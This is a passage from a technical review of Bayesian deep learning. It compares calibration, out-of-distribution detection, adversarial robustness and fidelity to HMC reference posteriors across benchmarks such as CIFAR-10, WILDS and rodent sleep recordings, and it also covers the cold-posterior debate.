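In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, the standard reference on calibration under shift, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared ordinary training, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference with a diagonal Gaussian, versions of dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer, and deep ensembles of ten networks. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they distorted the test images in 16 ways, at five intensities each. They also tested a text classifier and a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. For the click model, they simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categorical values with random ones.

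Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift increased. On the two image datasets, all methods had similarly low ECE under mild distortion, but ensembles had the lowest under strong distortion. Doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks brought no improvement under medium or strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage was not only due to their size. Five ensemble members gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles.

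Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and under small shifts but fell behind as the shift grew. On the advertising data, its Brier score was worse than that of the uncorrected network. A temperature fitted to familiar data can be too low after a shift. For example, model A's temperature of 3.31 matched its confidence to its accuracy of 0.80. If a shift reduces accuracy to 0.60 but leaves the logits as large as before, confidence remains at 0.80. The right temperature would then be 11.3, which can't be determined from the familiar data. An ensemble's confidence can fall without refitting if its members disagree more on the shifted inputs.

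The ranking of methods on MNIST did not carry over to the other datasets. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. It performed so poorly on the advertising data that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of their plots, and they found it hard to get working on ImageNet. These results are for 2019 algorithms, and IVON, a newer variational method, has since worked on ImageNet. Results on small datasets can still mislead, because testing only on MNIST would have favored the method that was hardest to use elsewhere.

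### Real shifts in six WILDS datasets

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that occur in practice, so Seligmann and colleagues used six datasets from WILDS, a collection whose shifts come from real applications.

| Dataset | Task | What differs in the shifted data | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Estimate an area's wealth from satellite images | Countries | Correlation, in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower |
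| iWildCam | Recognise 182 animal species | Camera locations | F1, averaged over species |
| FMoW | Recognise 62 types of building and land use | Years | Accuracy in the worst region |
| RxRx1 | Recognise 1,139 genetic treatments of cells | Experimental batches | Accuracy |
| CivilComments | Recognise toxic comments | Demographic groups mentioned | Accuracy in the worst group |
| Amazon | Predict star ratings from reviews | Reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |

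F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of animals found, and averaging it over species gives rare species the same weight as common ones. All networks started from pretrained weights, except on PovertyMap. Some methods treated the whole network as uncertain and others only its last layers. The next table shows results on three of the datasets. Each ECE is computed on the same images or comments as the score beside it.

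| Method | iWildCam F1 | iWildCam ECE | FMoW accuracy | FMoW ECE | CivilComments accuracy | CivilComments ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.280 | 0.140 | 0.310 | 0.526 | 0.420 | 0.353 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.312 | 0.019 | 0.342 | 0.271 | 0.419 | 0.349 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.274 | 0.138 | 0.307 | 0.520 | 0.326 | 0.417 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 0.316 | 0.014 | 0.353 | 0.253 | 0.326 | 0.412 |
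| SWAG | 0.302 | 0.117 | 0.308 | 0.501 | 0.448 | 0.197 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.337 | 0.033 | 0.338 | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.183 |
| Last-layer Bayes by Backprop | 0.282 | 0.097 | 0.306 | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.362 |
| Ensemble of the above | 0.312 | 0.015 | 0.339 | 0.233 | 0.525 | 0.338 |

On the two image tasks, ensembling improved both scores for every method in the table. On RxRx1, a deep ensemble raised accuracy from 8.3% to 12.2%. Replacing each member's point estimate with SWAG or dropout made a smaller difference. MultiSWAG had a higher F1 than the deep ensemble on iWildCam but a worse ECE, and the two methods performed almost equally on FMoW. The best-calibrated method in the table was still badly overconfident in the worst FMoW region. On PovertyMap, the differences in correlation were smaller than the statistical uncertainty, although ensembles had better-calibrated intervals.

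On the two text tasks, by contrast, ensembles were no more accurate than single networks and hardly better calibrated. All members started from the same pretrained DistilBERT, a small transformer, and Seligmann and colleagues suspect that they stayed close together and reached the same mode. The shared starting point cannot be the whole explanation, because the members of their image ensembles also started from shared pretrained weights, with only the last layers initialised differently. Shorter training is also unlikely to be the cause, because the iWildCam networks were trained for 97,000 updates and the CivilComments networks for 84,000. Both text tasks used the same architecture, so the failure may not extend to other language models.

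Bayes by Backprop on the last layers was much more accurate than the point estimate on the text tasks. It raised accuracy in the worst CivilComments group from 42.0% to 53.7%, and accuracy for the Amazon reviewer at the 10th percentile from 45.3% to 52.7%. Reducing the point estimate's weight decay closed only part of the gap on CivilComments, and last-layer versions of SWAG and dropout did not match the accuracy of Bayes by Backprop on Amazon. However, Bayes by Backprop was no better calibrated than the point estimate.

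The CivilComments results also show that a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for one group. The point estimate had an accuracy of 91.6% and an ECE of 0.012 over all comments, but its ECE in the worst group was 0.353. SWAG reduced the ECE in that group to 0.197 but raised the overall ECE to 0.152 because it was underconfident about most other comments. A report on shift should therefore give calibration for each group as well as overall.

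Last-layer Laplace did badly on two image tasks. On RxRx1, its accuracy was 1.0% with 10 weight samples and 6.1% with 100, so part of the poor result is sampling noise. The linearised predictions that Daxberger and colleagues recommend could have avoided this noise, and they are exact for the logits when only the last layer is uncertain, but Seligmann and colleagues used sampling to treat all methods alike. On FMoW, accuracy in the worst region was 21.2% and rose only to 24.3% with 1,000 samples, so noise does not explain that failure.

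### How batch normalisation spoiled a test

Seligmann and colleagues tried a seventh WILDS dataset, Camelyon17, but left it out of their main comparison. It contains images of stained tissue, and its shifted part contains the images that look most different from the rest. The networks they tested use batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each activation and divides by its standard deviation. These statistics come from the current batch during training, but at prediction time most implementations use running averages stored during training.

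A new stain can make the stored averages wrong. If an activation had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 in training, and the stain raises the mean to 7, a typical value after normalisation becomes 2 instead of 0. Later layers then receive values that were rare in training, whatever posterior approximation the method uses. When Seligmann and colleagues computed the statistics from the test batch instead, the performance gap between familiar and shifted images disappeared, as did the large differences between runs. A ranking based on the stored averages would mostly have measured how the networks happened to react to wrong statistics.

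A benchmark therefore has to use the same normalisation for every method and specify which one. Batch statistics are an imperfect solution because they make the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. A network without batch normalisation avoids both problems.

### Recalibration and local structure

Temperature scaling can be made more suitable for shifted data. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 image classifiers on eight tasks, including Camelyon17, and combined five training losses with ten corrections applied after training. For single networks, the most effective measure was to add a small number of unrelated images, photographs of textures, to the data used to fit the correction. When such images were included, methods designed for shift had no consistent advantage over simpler ones. As with the choice of training loss, gains under shift often came with worse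 results on familiar data.

Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data with every correction they used. Under shift, correcting each member before averaging improved calibration more than correcting the average. The recommendation for familiar data is the opposite, because an average of calibrated members can be underconfident. That lower confidence probably helps once accuracy falls. Adding unrelated images helped single networks a lot but gave ensembles a worse balance between calibration on familiar and shifted data. The study did not test Bayesian training methods, but its results provide stronger baselines for them than ordinary temperature scaling does.

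A similar trade-off arises when an ensemble has a distribution around each mode instead of a single point. Jordahn and colleagues found in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) that this can improve results on OOD data but lower performance on familiar data. The CIFAR-10 results of Seligmann and colleagues fit this pattern. In the table, a negative signed ECE again means overconfidence, and "corrupted" refers to the strongest distortions.

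| Method | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted | Signed ECE, clean | Signed ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.296 | 1.494 | −0.045 | −0.217 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.174 | 0.937 | 0.003 | −0.075 |
| SWAG | 0.250 | 0.927 | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.258 | 0.841 | 0.099 | 0.082 |

MultiSWAG had a much worse NLL than the deep ensemble on clean images but a better one on corrupted images, where its accuracy was no higher (72.8% against 73.3%). It was underconfident on both sets of images, so its better NLL under corruption may come only from lower confidence. Raising the deep ensemble's temperature would also have lowered its confidence.

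### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

Most of this evidence comes from images, but Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine methods on electrical recordings from rodents. They trained two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary mice to classify each four-second window as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The five shifted cohorts came from mice with narcolepsy, from other laboratories and, in one case, from rats. The table gives the U-Sleep results; higher F1 and lower NLL are better.

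| Method | NLL, familiar | NLL, shifted | F1, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.186 | 0.481 | 76.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 76.0 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.186 | 0.481 | 76.0 |
| SWA | 0.141 | 0.435 | 78.0 |
| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 79.2 |
| SGLD | 0.152 | 0.362 | 80.6 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.142 | 0.299 | 82.1 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.133 | 0.311 | 82.5 |

Averaging predictions reduced NLL far more under shift. The deep ensemble lowered it by 0.044 on familiar recordings and by 0.182 on shifted ones. Temperature scaling helped little on either, so averaging did more than lower confidence overall. SWA, which uses a single set of averaged weights, achieved almost all of SWAG's improvement on familiar recordings but less than half of it under shift.

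Local structure helped less consistently. Under shift, SWAG had a better NLL than SWA with both networks, and MultiSWAG outperformed an ensemble of SWA networks on the same measure. But the plain deep ensemble had the best average NLL under shift with both networks. MultiSWAG came first when Sørensen and colleagues ranked the methods within each cohort and averaged the ranks. Two of the cohorts contain only four recordings each. In most cohorts, several conditions change at once, so the loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to any one cause.

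### Measuring OOD detection

To test OOD detection, one gives every input an uncertainty score u and compares each outside input with each familiar one. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the outside input has the higher score:

AUROC = (1/(nm)) Σ_i Σ_j (1[u(x_j) > u(x_i)] + ½ · 1[u(x_j) = u(x_i)])

Here i indexes the n familiar inputs and j the m outside ones. If the familiar inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and the outside inputs have scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the outside input has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

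The score u can be total uncertainty or knowledge uncertainty, and the choice can reverse the order of two inputs. Take the earlier two-class example, in which two posterior samples either both gave 0.5 or gave 0.9 and 0.1. If the first case is a blurred but familiar image and the second an outside image, total uncertainty is the same for both, while knowledge uncertainty is higher for the outside image. Suppose instead that both samples give the outside image 0.6, while the familiar image gets 0.99 from one and 0.90 from the other. Total uncertainty is then 0.673 for the outside image and 0.213 for the familiar one, which is the right order. Knowledge uncertainty puts them in the wrong order, with zero for the outside image and 0.022 for the familiar one. A benchmark should report both scores, but it can compare point estimates only on total uncertainty, because their knowledge uncertainty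 is always zero.

The choice of outside data can change the AUROC more than the choice of method does. In the text experiment of Ovadia and colleagues, most methods were more uncertain about sentences from an unrelated collection than about newsgroup posts on topics absent from training. The training procedure of Hein and colleagues removed overconfidence on noise but not on photographs of unfamiliar classes. Mixing easy and hard outside data makes the AUROC almost arbitrary, because it depends on the proportions. If a method has an AUROC of 0.99 on noise and 0.70 on photographs similar to the training data, an equal mixture gives 0.845, and a mixture with 90% noise gives 0.961. Separate results for near and distant datasets are more informative.

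Detection results also depend on whether uncertainty is scored for single inputs or averaged over many. Sørensen and colleagues averaged entropy over the 21,600 windows in each recording before comparing familiar recordings with shifted ones. With U-Sleep, the AUROC rose from 0.72 for the point estimate to 0.81 for the deep ensemble and 0.83 for MultiSWAG. Scores for single windows would be noisier, so these values are not comparable with results for single images.

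Some methods use out-of-distribution (OOD) examples for training or tuning. For instance, one can choose the prior variance of a Laplace approximation partly by how well the approximation performs on OOD data. If the same dataset is then used for testing, the AUROC no longer measures how well the method detects unforeseen inputs. Ovadia and colleagues left dedicated OOD detectors out of their comparison partly because some need a known OOD dataset.

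### Whether label uncertainty can reveal foreign inputs

A classifier's uncertainty is about which label is right, whereas out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is about whether the input came from the training distribution. Even with better inference, the classifier's uncertainty may not reveal whether an input is OOD. The classifier can be uncertain about an ambiguous image from the training distribution, yet confident about an OOD image that contains the features it uses to separate its classes.

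The X-ray classifier from the first section shows that even the exact posterior can give confident predictions on an unfamiliar input. The training data contain only the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which determine the sum of the weights precisely, say as 4 with a standard deviation of 0.14. If a faulty detector produces the input (3, 3), the logit is three times this sum, so it has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 0.42. Nearly every posterior sample then gives disease a probability above 0.9999, so both total and knowledge uncertainty are close to zero.

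The sleep study contains evidence for the objection. Spindle and Somnotate, two older sleep-scoring programs that Sørensen and colleagues used as baselines, had the worst NLL under shift (0.676 and 0.863) but detected shifted recordings best (AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86). The U-Sleep point estimate had an AUROC of only 0.44 for finding windows that human scorers had marked as artefacts, so its uncertainty tended to be lower on these windows than on clean ones. *Trust Issues (2020)*, a study of medical tables, also concludes that uncertainty estimation does not enable reliable OOD detection.

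Defenders of the Bayesian approach can answer that the objection applies mainly to total uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty at least separates ambiguity from lack of data, since it is low for an ambiguous image that resembles many training examples. This answers only half of the objection, because the input (3, 3) also has low knowledge uncertainty. Far from the data, the predictions of the posterior samples depend heavily on the prior. D'Angelo and Henning, in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2022), found that even proper Bayesian inference does not necessarily detect OOD inputs well with the priors that common network designs imply.

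A more practical reply is that users care about wrong predictions, not where an input came from. If the classifier correctly recognises a shadow on a film from an unknown scanner, it need not reject the film. This is a good reason to test whether uncertainty predicts errors, but it does not help with inputs that belong to no class, since every confident answer to them is wrong. Averaging improved detection for most methods in the sleep study, so label uncertainty can be a useful signal even if it is not a reliable detector. A system that must reject foreign inputs should also be compared with methods that model the inputs themselves.

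### Manipulated inputs

An adversarial change is a small change to an input, chosen to make a particular model fail. Some benchmarks of fine-tuned models add random noise to medical images, but random noise is a form of shift and does not test robustness to adversarial changes. Searches for adversarial changes usually use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

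Carbone, Wicker and colleagues, in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), argued that Bayesian averaging protects against these attacks. Real images occupy only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values. Training determines what a network does along this surface but not in directions that leave it, and individual networks are vulnerable in those directions. Carbone and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very large networks and unlimited data, the gradients of the posterior samples in these directions average to zero.

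The X-ray classifier has the same structure. Its training inputs lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and the change in the logit when an input moves off this line depends on w₁ − w₂. Moving the input from (1, 1) to (−1, 3) changes the logit of the network with weights (4, 0) from 4 to −4, which reverses the diagnosis. Under the exact posterior, w₁ − w₂ is symmetric around zero, so the mean logit stays at 4. If the standard deviation of w₁ − w₂ is 1.41, the average probability falls from 0.982 to about 0.88, and the diagnosis remains correct.

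This protection requires the symmetry. A Gaussian centred on the weights (4, 0) lacks it, as does an ensemble of a few networks. The result describes gradients at the data points under idealised conditions and does not rule out larger changes found in other ways. Carbone and colleagues supported the theory with experiments on MNIST and similar small images, using HMC and variational inference.

Feng, Rudner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Attacking Bayes* (2024). They tested several current approximate methods and HMC, and found all of them highly vulnerable, even to fairly simple attacks. The failures affected both the averaged predictions and the use of uncertainty to detect manipulated inputs or inputs from unfamiliar classes. They attributed earlier reports of robustness to conceptual and experimental errors. Their results show that practitioners cannot rely on the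 theorem, even when they sample with HMC, the most accurate method available, though the results do not refute the theorem itself.

The most important rule for a benchmark is to search for input changes that harm the averaged prediction, since that is what the system outputs. A change that causes an error in one member of a ten-member ensemble may leave the other nine correct, so the ensemble appears robust even though a different change might cause errors in most members at once. If the system draws new weights for every prediction, the evaluation has to average over enough draws to keep sampling noise from hiding the most harmful direction. When the system uses uncertainty to decide which inputs to reject, the evaluation must also look for changes that keep uncertainty low.

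Numerical problems can also make a model seem robust. When the network is extremely confident in the true class, the gradient of the NLL is so small that a computer may round it to zero. The search for a harmful change then has no direction to follow, even though such a change exists. One way to check for this is to relax the limit on the size of the change until an image could turn into one of another class. If accuracy is still high, the search has failed and the reported robustness is invalid.

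## Checking an approximation against the true posterior

A test score depends on both the model, including its prior, and the inference, so errors in one can hide errors in the other. Suppose 90% of a group of patients are sick, but a poor prior leads the exact posterior to predict a probability of 0.7, which gives an expected NLL of 0.441. An approximate method that misses part of the posterior and predicts 0.9 has a better expected NLL, 0.325, because its overconfidence relative to the exact posterior cancels the underconfidence caused by the prior. On another dataset, the two errors might add up instead.

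This is why some researchers want to measure fidelity, the closeness of an approximation to the true posterior, separately from predictive quality. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the report on a competition devoted to fidelity, argues that correct inference should give more reliable results in many settings, including untested ones.

Farquhar (2022) disagrees in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, arguing that the classical arguments for the rationality of Bayesian reasoning apply only to exact inference and so give no reason to prefer one approximation to another. He adds that an approximation that looks crude may do little harm in a particular network. For example, under mild assumptions, a network with three sufficiently wide layers can produce any predictive distribution even if its weights are independent. Farquhar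 would judge a method by its expected usefulness on tasks that depend on Bayesian behaviour, such as learning from data that arrive in sequence. The disagreement depends on how far one trusts the model. Fidelity should carry over to new tasks when the prior and likelihood are good, but a faithful method also reproduces any faults they have.

### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Measuring fidelity requires a reference, and the usual choice is HMC. It treats the weights θ as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape whose height is −f(θ), where

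f(θ) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ)

This is the log posterior without the intractable evidence, which is the same for all θ and cancels later. Each iteration has three stages:

1. Draw a random momentum r for every weight from a standard Gaussian. This gives the particle a push in a random direction.
2. Simulate its path in small steps of size Δ. Each step changes the momentum by (Δ/2)∇f(θ), moves the weights by Δr, and changes the momentum by (Δ/2)∇f(θ) again, using the gradient at the new position.
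3. Accept the end of the path, (θ′, r′), with probability min{1, exp[f(θ′) − ½‖r′‖² − f(θ) + ½‖r‖²]}. After a rejection, the old weights count as a sample once more.

An exact simulation would keep the total energy, −f(θ) + ½‖r‖², constant, and HMC would accept every path. The finite steps cause small energy errors, which the third stage corrects. For example, if a single weight has a standard Gaussian posterior, f(θ) = −θ²/2. One step of size 0.5 from θ = 1 and r = 0.5 leads to θ = 1.125 and r = −0.031. The energy rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so HMC accepts the move with probability 0.992.

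The length of the path determines how much successive samples resemble each other. For a Gaussian with standard deviation α in every direction, the particle oscillates with period 2πα. After a quarter of a period, its position depends only on the momentum it started with, so the new sample is independent of the old one. Most of a network's weights have about the same spread under the posterior as under the prior, so a path of length πα/2, with α the standard deviation of the prior, is a sensible choice even though the posterior is not such a Gaussian.

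### The 2021 reference run

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applies this rule to a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. With a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, each path took 70,248 steps. Every step needs the gradient over the whole training set, so a single sample required as much computation as 70,248 epochs of training, compared with 500 epochs for the paper's SGD network. Larger steps would have reduced the computation, but in a short trial the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at 10⁻⁵ to 22% at 10⁻⁴.

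They ran three chains from different random starts on 512 TPUs, Google's processors for machine learning. Each sample took about an hour. They discarded the first 50 samples of each chain and kept 240 from each, for a total of 720. The run used more than 60 million epochs of computation, enough to train about 120,000 ordinary networks.

They also changed the network to give it a well-defined, smooth posterior. They replaced batch normalisation with a normalisation that treats each image separately, and the ReLU with a smooth activation function that raised the acceptance rate. They trained without the usual data augmentation (random cropping and flipping of images) and used 40,960 of the 50,000 training images so that the data divided evenly among the processors.

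On ordinary test images, HMC was more accurate and had a better log-likelihood than SGD, a deep ensemble of 50 networks, diagonal variational inference and SGLD. The same was true on CIFAR-100 and on a film-review sentiment task. HMC's calibration was good but no better than that of the other averaging methods, and its predictions were slightly underconfident. Individual samples were often far too confident. For some images, the probability of the true class varied between nearly zero and nearly one across samples, and only the average over samples was sensible.

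HMC was also slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC was 0.857 against the ensemble's 0.853 for CIFAR-100 photographs, and 0.881 against 0.853 for house numbers. A dedicated detector reached 0.882 for the photographs and 0.991 for the house numbers. But on corrupted versions of the test images, HMC was the worst of the methods compared, and under strong corruption even a single SGD network beat it.

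### Measuring the distance to the reference

Two measures compare a method's predictions p_i with the HMC predictions p̂_i on n test inputs:

agreement = (1/n) Σ_i 1[the top class of p_i is the top class of p̂_i]

total variation = (1/n) Σ_i ½ Σ_c |p_i(c) − p̂_i(c)|

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other. If HMC gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the method gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the top classes disagree although the total variation is 0.02. If HMC gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the method gives 0.95 and 0.05, the top classes agree but the total variation is 0.35.

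The table gives the results of Izmailov and colleagues for CIFAR-10. The first row compares one HMC chain with the other two combined.

| Method | Accuracy (%), clean | Agreement (%), clean | Total variation, clean | Accuracy (%), corrupted | Agreement (%), corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 89.64 | 94.01 | 0.074 | 70.91 | 86.00 | 0.133 |
| Point estimate, SGD | 83.44 | 85.48 | 0.190 | 71.04 | 72.01 | 0.334 |
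| Diagonal variational inference | 86.45 | 88.75 | 0.136 | 75.40 | 75.47 | 0.245 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49 | 91.52 | 0.115 | 76.99 | 79.29 | 0.220 |
| SGLD | 89.32 | 91.54 | 0.110 | 78.80 | 77.99 | 0.214 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | 89.38 | 91.98 | 0.109 | 78.20 | 78.98 | 0.203 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, cyclical steps | 89.63 | 92.67 | 0.099 | 76.43 | 80.93 | 0.194 |

Two methods can be equally accurate and still make different predictions. The cyclical sampler matched the accuracy of an HMC chain almost exactly but chose a different class for 7.3% of the clean images. On the corrupted images, SGLD was the most accurate method, although the cyclical sampler was closer to HMC.

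The deep ensemble came closer to HMC than variational inference did, which Izmailov and colleagues take as evidence for regarding ensembles as Bayesian. They also write that the ensemble was closer to HMC in total variation than SGLD and stochastic gradient HMC were on clean images, but their table shows that both methods were slightly closer than the ensemble. Their abstract's claim that ensembles and SGLD are about equally close to HMC is safer.

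### The NeurIPS competition and the case for single-mode methods

Several of the same researchers then organised a competition at NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, in which entrants tried to match HMC predictions. According to *neurips bdl competition* (2021), the organisers' website, the light track used only CIFAR-10. The extended track added retinal photographs, other medical images and regression tasks with gaps in the training data. Entrants had to use a prescribed network for each task, since a different network has a different posterior. They could use data augmentation, but *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, the competition's list of questions and answers, notes that the HMC sampler did not use it.

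There were hundreds of submissions, and all the winners used ensembles or other approximations with several modes. Team ApproxBayes' *Neurips* (2021) reports that the team won both tracks. Its members included Yuesong Shen, later the first author of the IVON paper. RIKEN AIP (2021), the Japanese institute where most of the team worked, says the entry was based on two papers on the Bayesian learning rule. One of them is about keeping curvature estimates positive, the problem that IVON's correction solves.

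*SAE* (Delaunoy and Louppe, 2022) describes the entry that came second in the light track and third in the extended one. It builds on anchored ensembles, which pull each member's weights towards a random anchor of its own, rather than towards zero as weight decay does. In the X-ray example, the data don't constrain w₁ − w₂, so every member keeps the difference set by its anchor. The ensemble therefore has the right kind of spread, unlike an ordinary ensemble with weight decay. Delaunoy and Louppe reduced the computation by changing the anchored loss only slightly from one member to the next, so that each member could start from the previous one and converge quickly.

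The organisers concluded that covering several modes matters a great deal. But when Seligmann and colleagues compared standard methods with the HMC samples for the ResNet-20 in 2023, they found that describing the region around one mode helped more than adding further modes as single points, although doing both worked best. SWAG, Monte Carlo dropout and iVON, the earlier version of IVON, were all closer to HMC in total variation than a deep ensemble was. Ensembles of these methods were closer still, with MultiiVON first and MultiSWAG second at every level of corruption. The point estimate was farthest from HMC, and last-layer Laplace was only slightly closer.

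iVON uses the same diagonal Gaussian as the variational method that did badly in 2021, so much of that earlier failure probably came from the optimisation. Confidence may explain another part of the ranking. Izmailov and colleagues found that their SGD network, deep ensemble and variational method were all more confident than HMC. A method that lowers confidence on every input will move closer to such a reference, even if it has learned nothing about the posterior. SWAG was underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images, as HMC was, while the deep ensemble was well calibrated. Giving the ensemble a temperature that matches HMC's average confidence, and only then measuring total variation, would show how much of SWAG's advantage remains.

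### How far the chains agree with each other

HMC converges to the exact posterior only in the limit of infinitely many samples, and no test can prove that a finite run has come close, because a chain may never find a region that contains most of the probability. The usual check is R̂, the ratio of the spread of values pooled across all chains to the average spread within one chain. It is near one if the chains cover the same range. Izmailov and colleagues found R̂ below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images and 98% of those on film reviews. R̂ was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space, but they mostly agreed on the predictions.

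Sharma and colleagues repeated the check on corrupted images, using the published samples. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of the clean CIFAR-10 test images but for less than 60% under some corruptions. To test whether the small number of samples could explain the disagreement, they created artificial chains by resampling the first one with replacement. These agreed on more than 94% of the images in every dataset. So the real chains differed because each had explored only part of the posterior, and further chains would probably have found other parts.

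Their measure is stricter than the agreement in the table because it counts an image only when all three chains agree. When they do not, at least two of the three pairs disagree, so an overall agreement of 60% means that two randomly chosen chains disagree, on average, on at least about 27% of the images. On those corruptions, a perfect sampler could look like a poor approximation if it were compared with a single chain.

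Averaging the three chains makes the reference more accurate. If their errors are independent, the average should be about 0.47 times as far from the true prediction as one chain is from the average of the other two. From the values in the table, that is roughly 0.035 on clean images and 0.063 on corrupted ones. A method's measured distance from the posterior can be off by at most this amount, so the order of two methods is certain only if their measured distances differ by more than twice as much. The gap of 0.091 between SGD and the cyclical sampler on clean images is large enough, but the gap of 0.005 between the deep ensemble and SGLD is not. Smaller gaps may still be real. Errors shared by all three chains would make the uncertainty larger.

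Seligmann and colleagues mention the criticism of the samples and warn that matching predictions does not prove a match in weight space. A low total variation is best read as similarity to one careful HMC run with one network and one prior. The metric is still useful for identifying methods that are far off.

The 2021 samples have kept their status despite these doubts. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review from July, still calls full-data HMC a "gold-standard reference posterior". *The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026), a position paper that argues for sampling, concedes that common samplers often got stuck in regions of low probability. It says HMC and the No-U-Turn Sampler, which sets the path length automatically, had some success but were slow in high dimensions and hard to configure.

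### How exact averaging can do harm under shift

HMC's poor accuracy on corrupted images raises the possibility that some approximate methods are robust because they approximate the posterior badly. To find the cause of HMC's poor accuracy, Izmailov and colleagues tested a small network on MNIST digits with added random noise. At a noise level of 3, SGD classified nearly 60% of the digits correctly, compared with about 20% for a single HMC sample. They pointed out that HMC samples fit the training data less well than an SGD solution. Averaging the samples makes up for this on clean images but could not on noisy ones.

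Izmailov and three other colleagues gave a more specific explanation in a second paper of 2021, on covariate shift. It starts from directions in which the training inputs never vary. The pixels along the edge of an MNIST image, for example, are always zero. Let c be a direction of length one for which c·x = 0 for every training input x, and split the weights of a first-layer unit into

w = u + tc

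where u is perpendicular to c. On the training data, w·x equals u·x, so the likelihood does not depend on t. If the prior is a Gaussian with the same variance α² in every direction, t is independent of u, and its posterior is identical to its prior:

p(t | D) = p(t) = N(0, α²)

Every posterior sample therefore has a random value of t, which changes the unit's activation by t(c·x) when an input has c·x ≠ 0. A point estimate trained with weight decay avoids this problem because the penalty shrinks t to zero.

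Suppose 100 edge pixels change from zero to one and the prior variance is 0.2. The resulting change in activation has variance 20 and standard deviation 4.5. In a two-class model with one layer and a logit of 4 for the right class, about 19% of the samples would become wrong, and the average probability would fall from 0.982 to 0.79. The averaged prediction is still correct because the changes are symmetric around zero. In a deep network, the random activations pass through more layers, which may not respond symmetrically, so the average can favour a wrong class.

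The same random weights helped in the X-ray example, where they rightly led to a probability of 0.5 when the shadow and the scanner mark conflicted. Whether they help depends on whether the new variation matters for the label. Ignoring noise at the edge of an image is right, but ignoring a new medical sign could be dangerous, and the training data do not distinguish the two cases. The follow-up paper's remedy is a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs hardly vary, which assumes these directions are irrelevant.

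Some evidence from outside image classification is consistent with this. Sharma and colleagues tested HMC on regression data after sorting the examples by one input and holding out the middle tenth for testing. As they increased the share of a small network's weights that HMC sampled, predictions on that middle tenth improved and then got worse, while predictions on ordinary test data improved and then levelled off.

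### The dispute over cold posteriors

In 2020, Florian Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single SGD network unless the sampler used a temperature T well below one. This produces a "cold posterior", which concentrates the samples near the best-fitting weights. If the exact posterior needs this correction, the prior or the likelihood must be flawed, and matching the posterior closely would be a poor goal.

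Izmailov and colleagues disputed the finding. When they ran HMC on film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of any temperature they tried, though colder posteriors slightly improved ECE. They then ran Wenzel and colleagues' sampler on CIFAR-10, with and without data augmentation.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 (%) | Accuracy, T = 0.1 (%) | NLL, T = 1 | NLL, T = 0.1 |
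|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.46 | 91.12 | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Per image | Yes | 85.47 | 89.63 | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | No | 86.93 | 85.20 | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Per image | No | 84.27 | 80.84 | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped when the images were augmented and did harm when they were not, whichever normalisation the network used. A likely reason is that augmentation shows the network many versions of each image, but the likelihood counts the image only once. If the versions are equivalent to k separate examples, the likelihood should count each image k times, which has the same effect on the likelihood as a temperature of 1/k.

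Laurence Aitchison proposed a related explanation in 2020. People who build image datasets often keep only images that several labelers gave the same label. If three labelers must agree, the chance of seeing a given label is proportional to the cube of its probability, so the usual likelihood again understates the evidence. Inaccurate sampling could also contribute. With large steps and small batches, SGLD spreads its samples too widely, and cooling compensates. On the film reviews, Wenzel and colleagues obtained good results at T = 1 with large batches.

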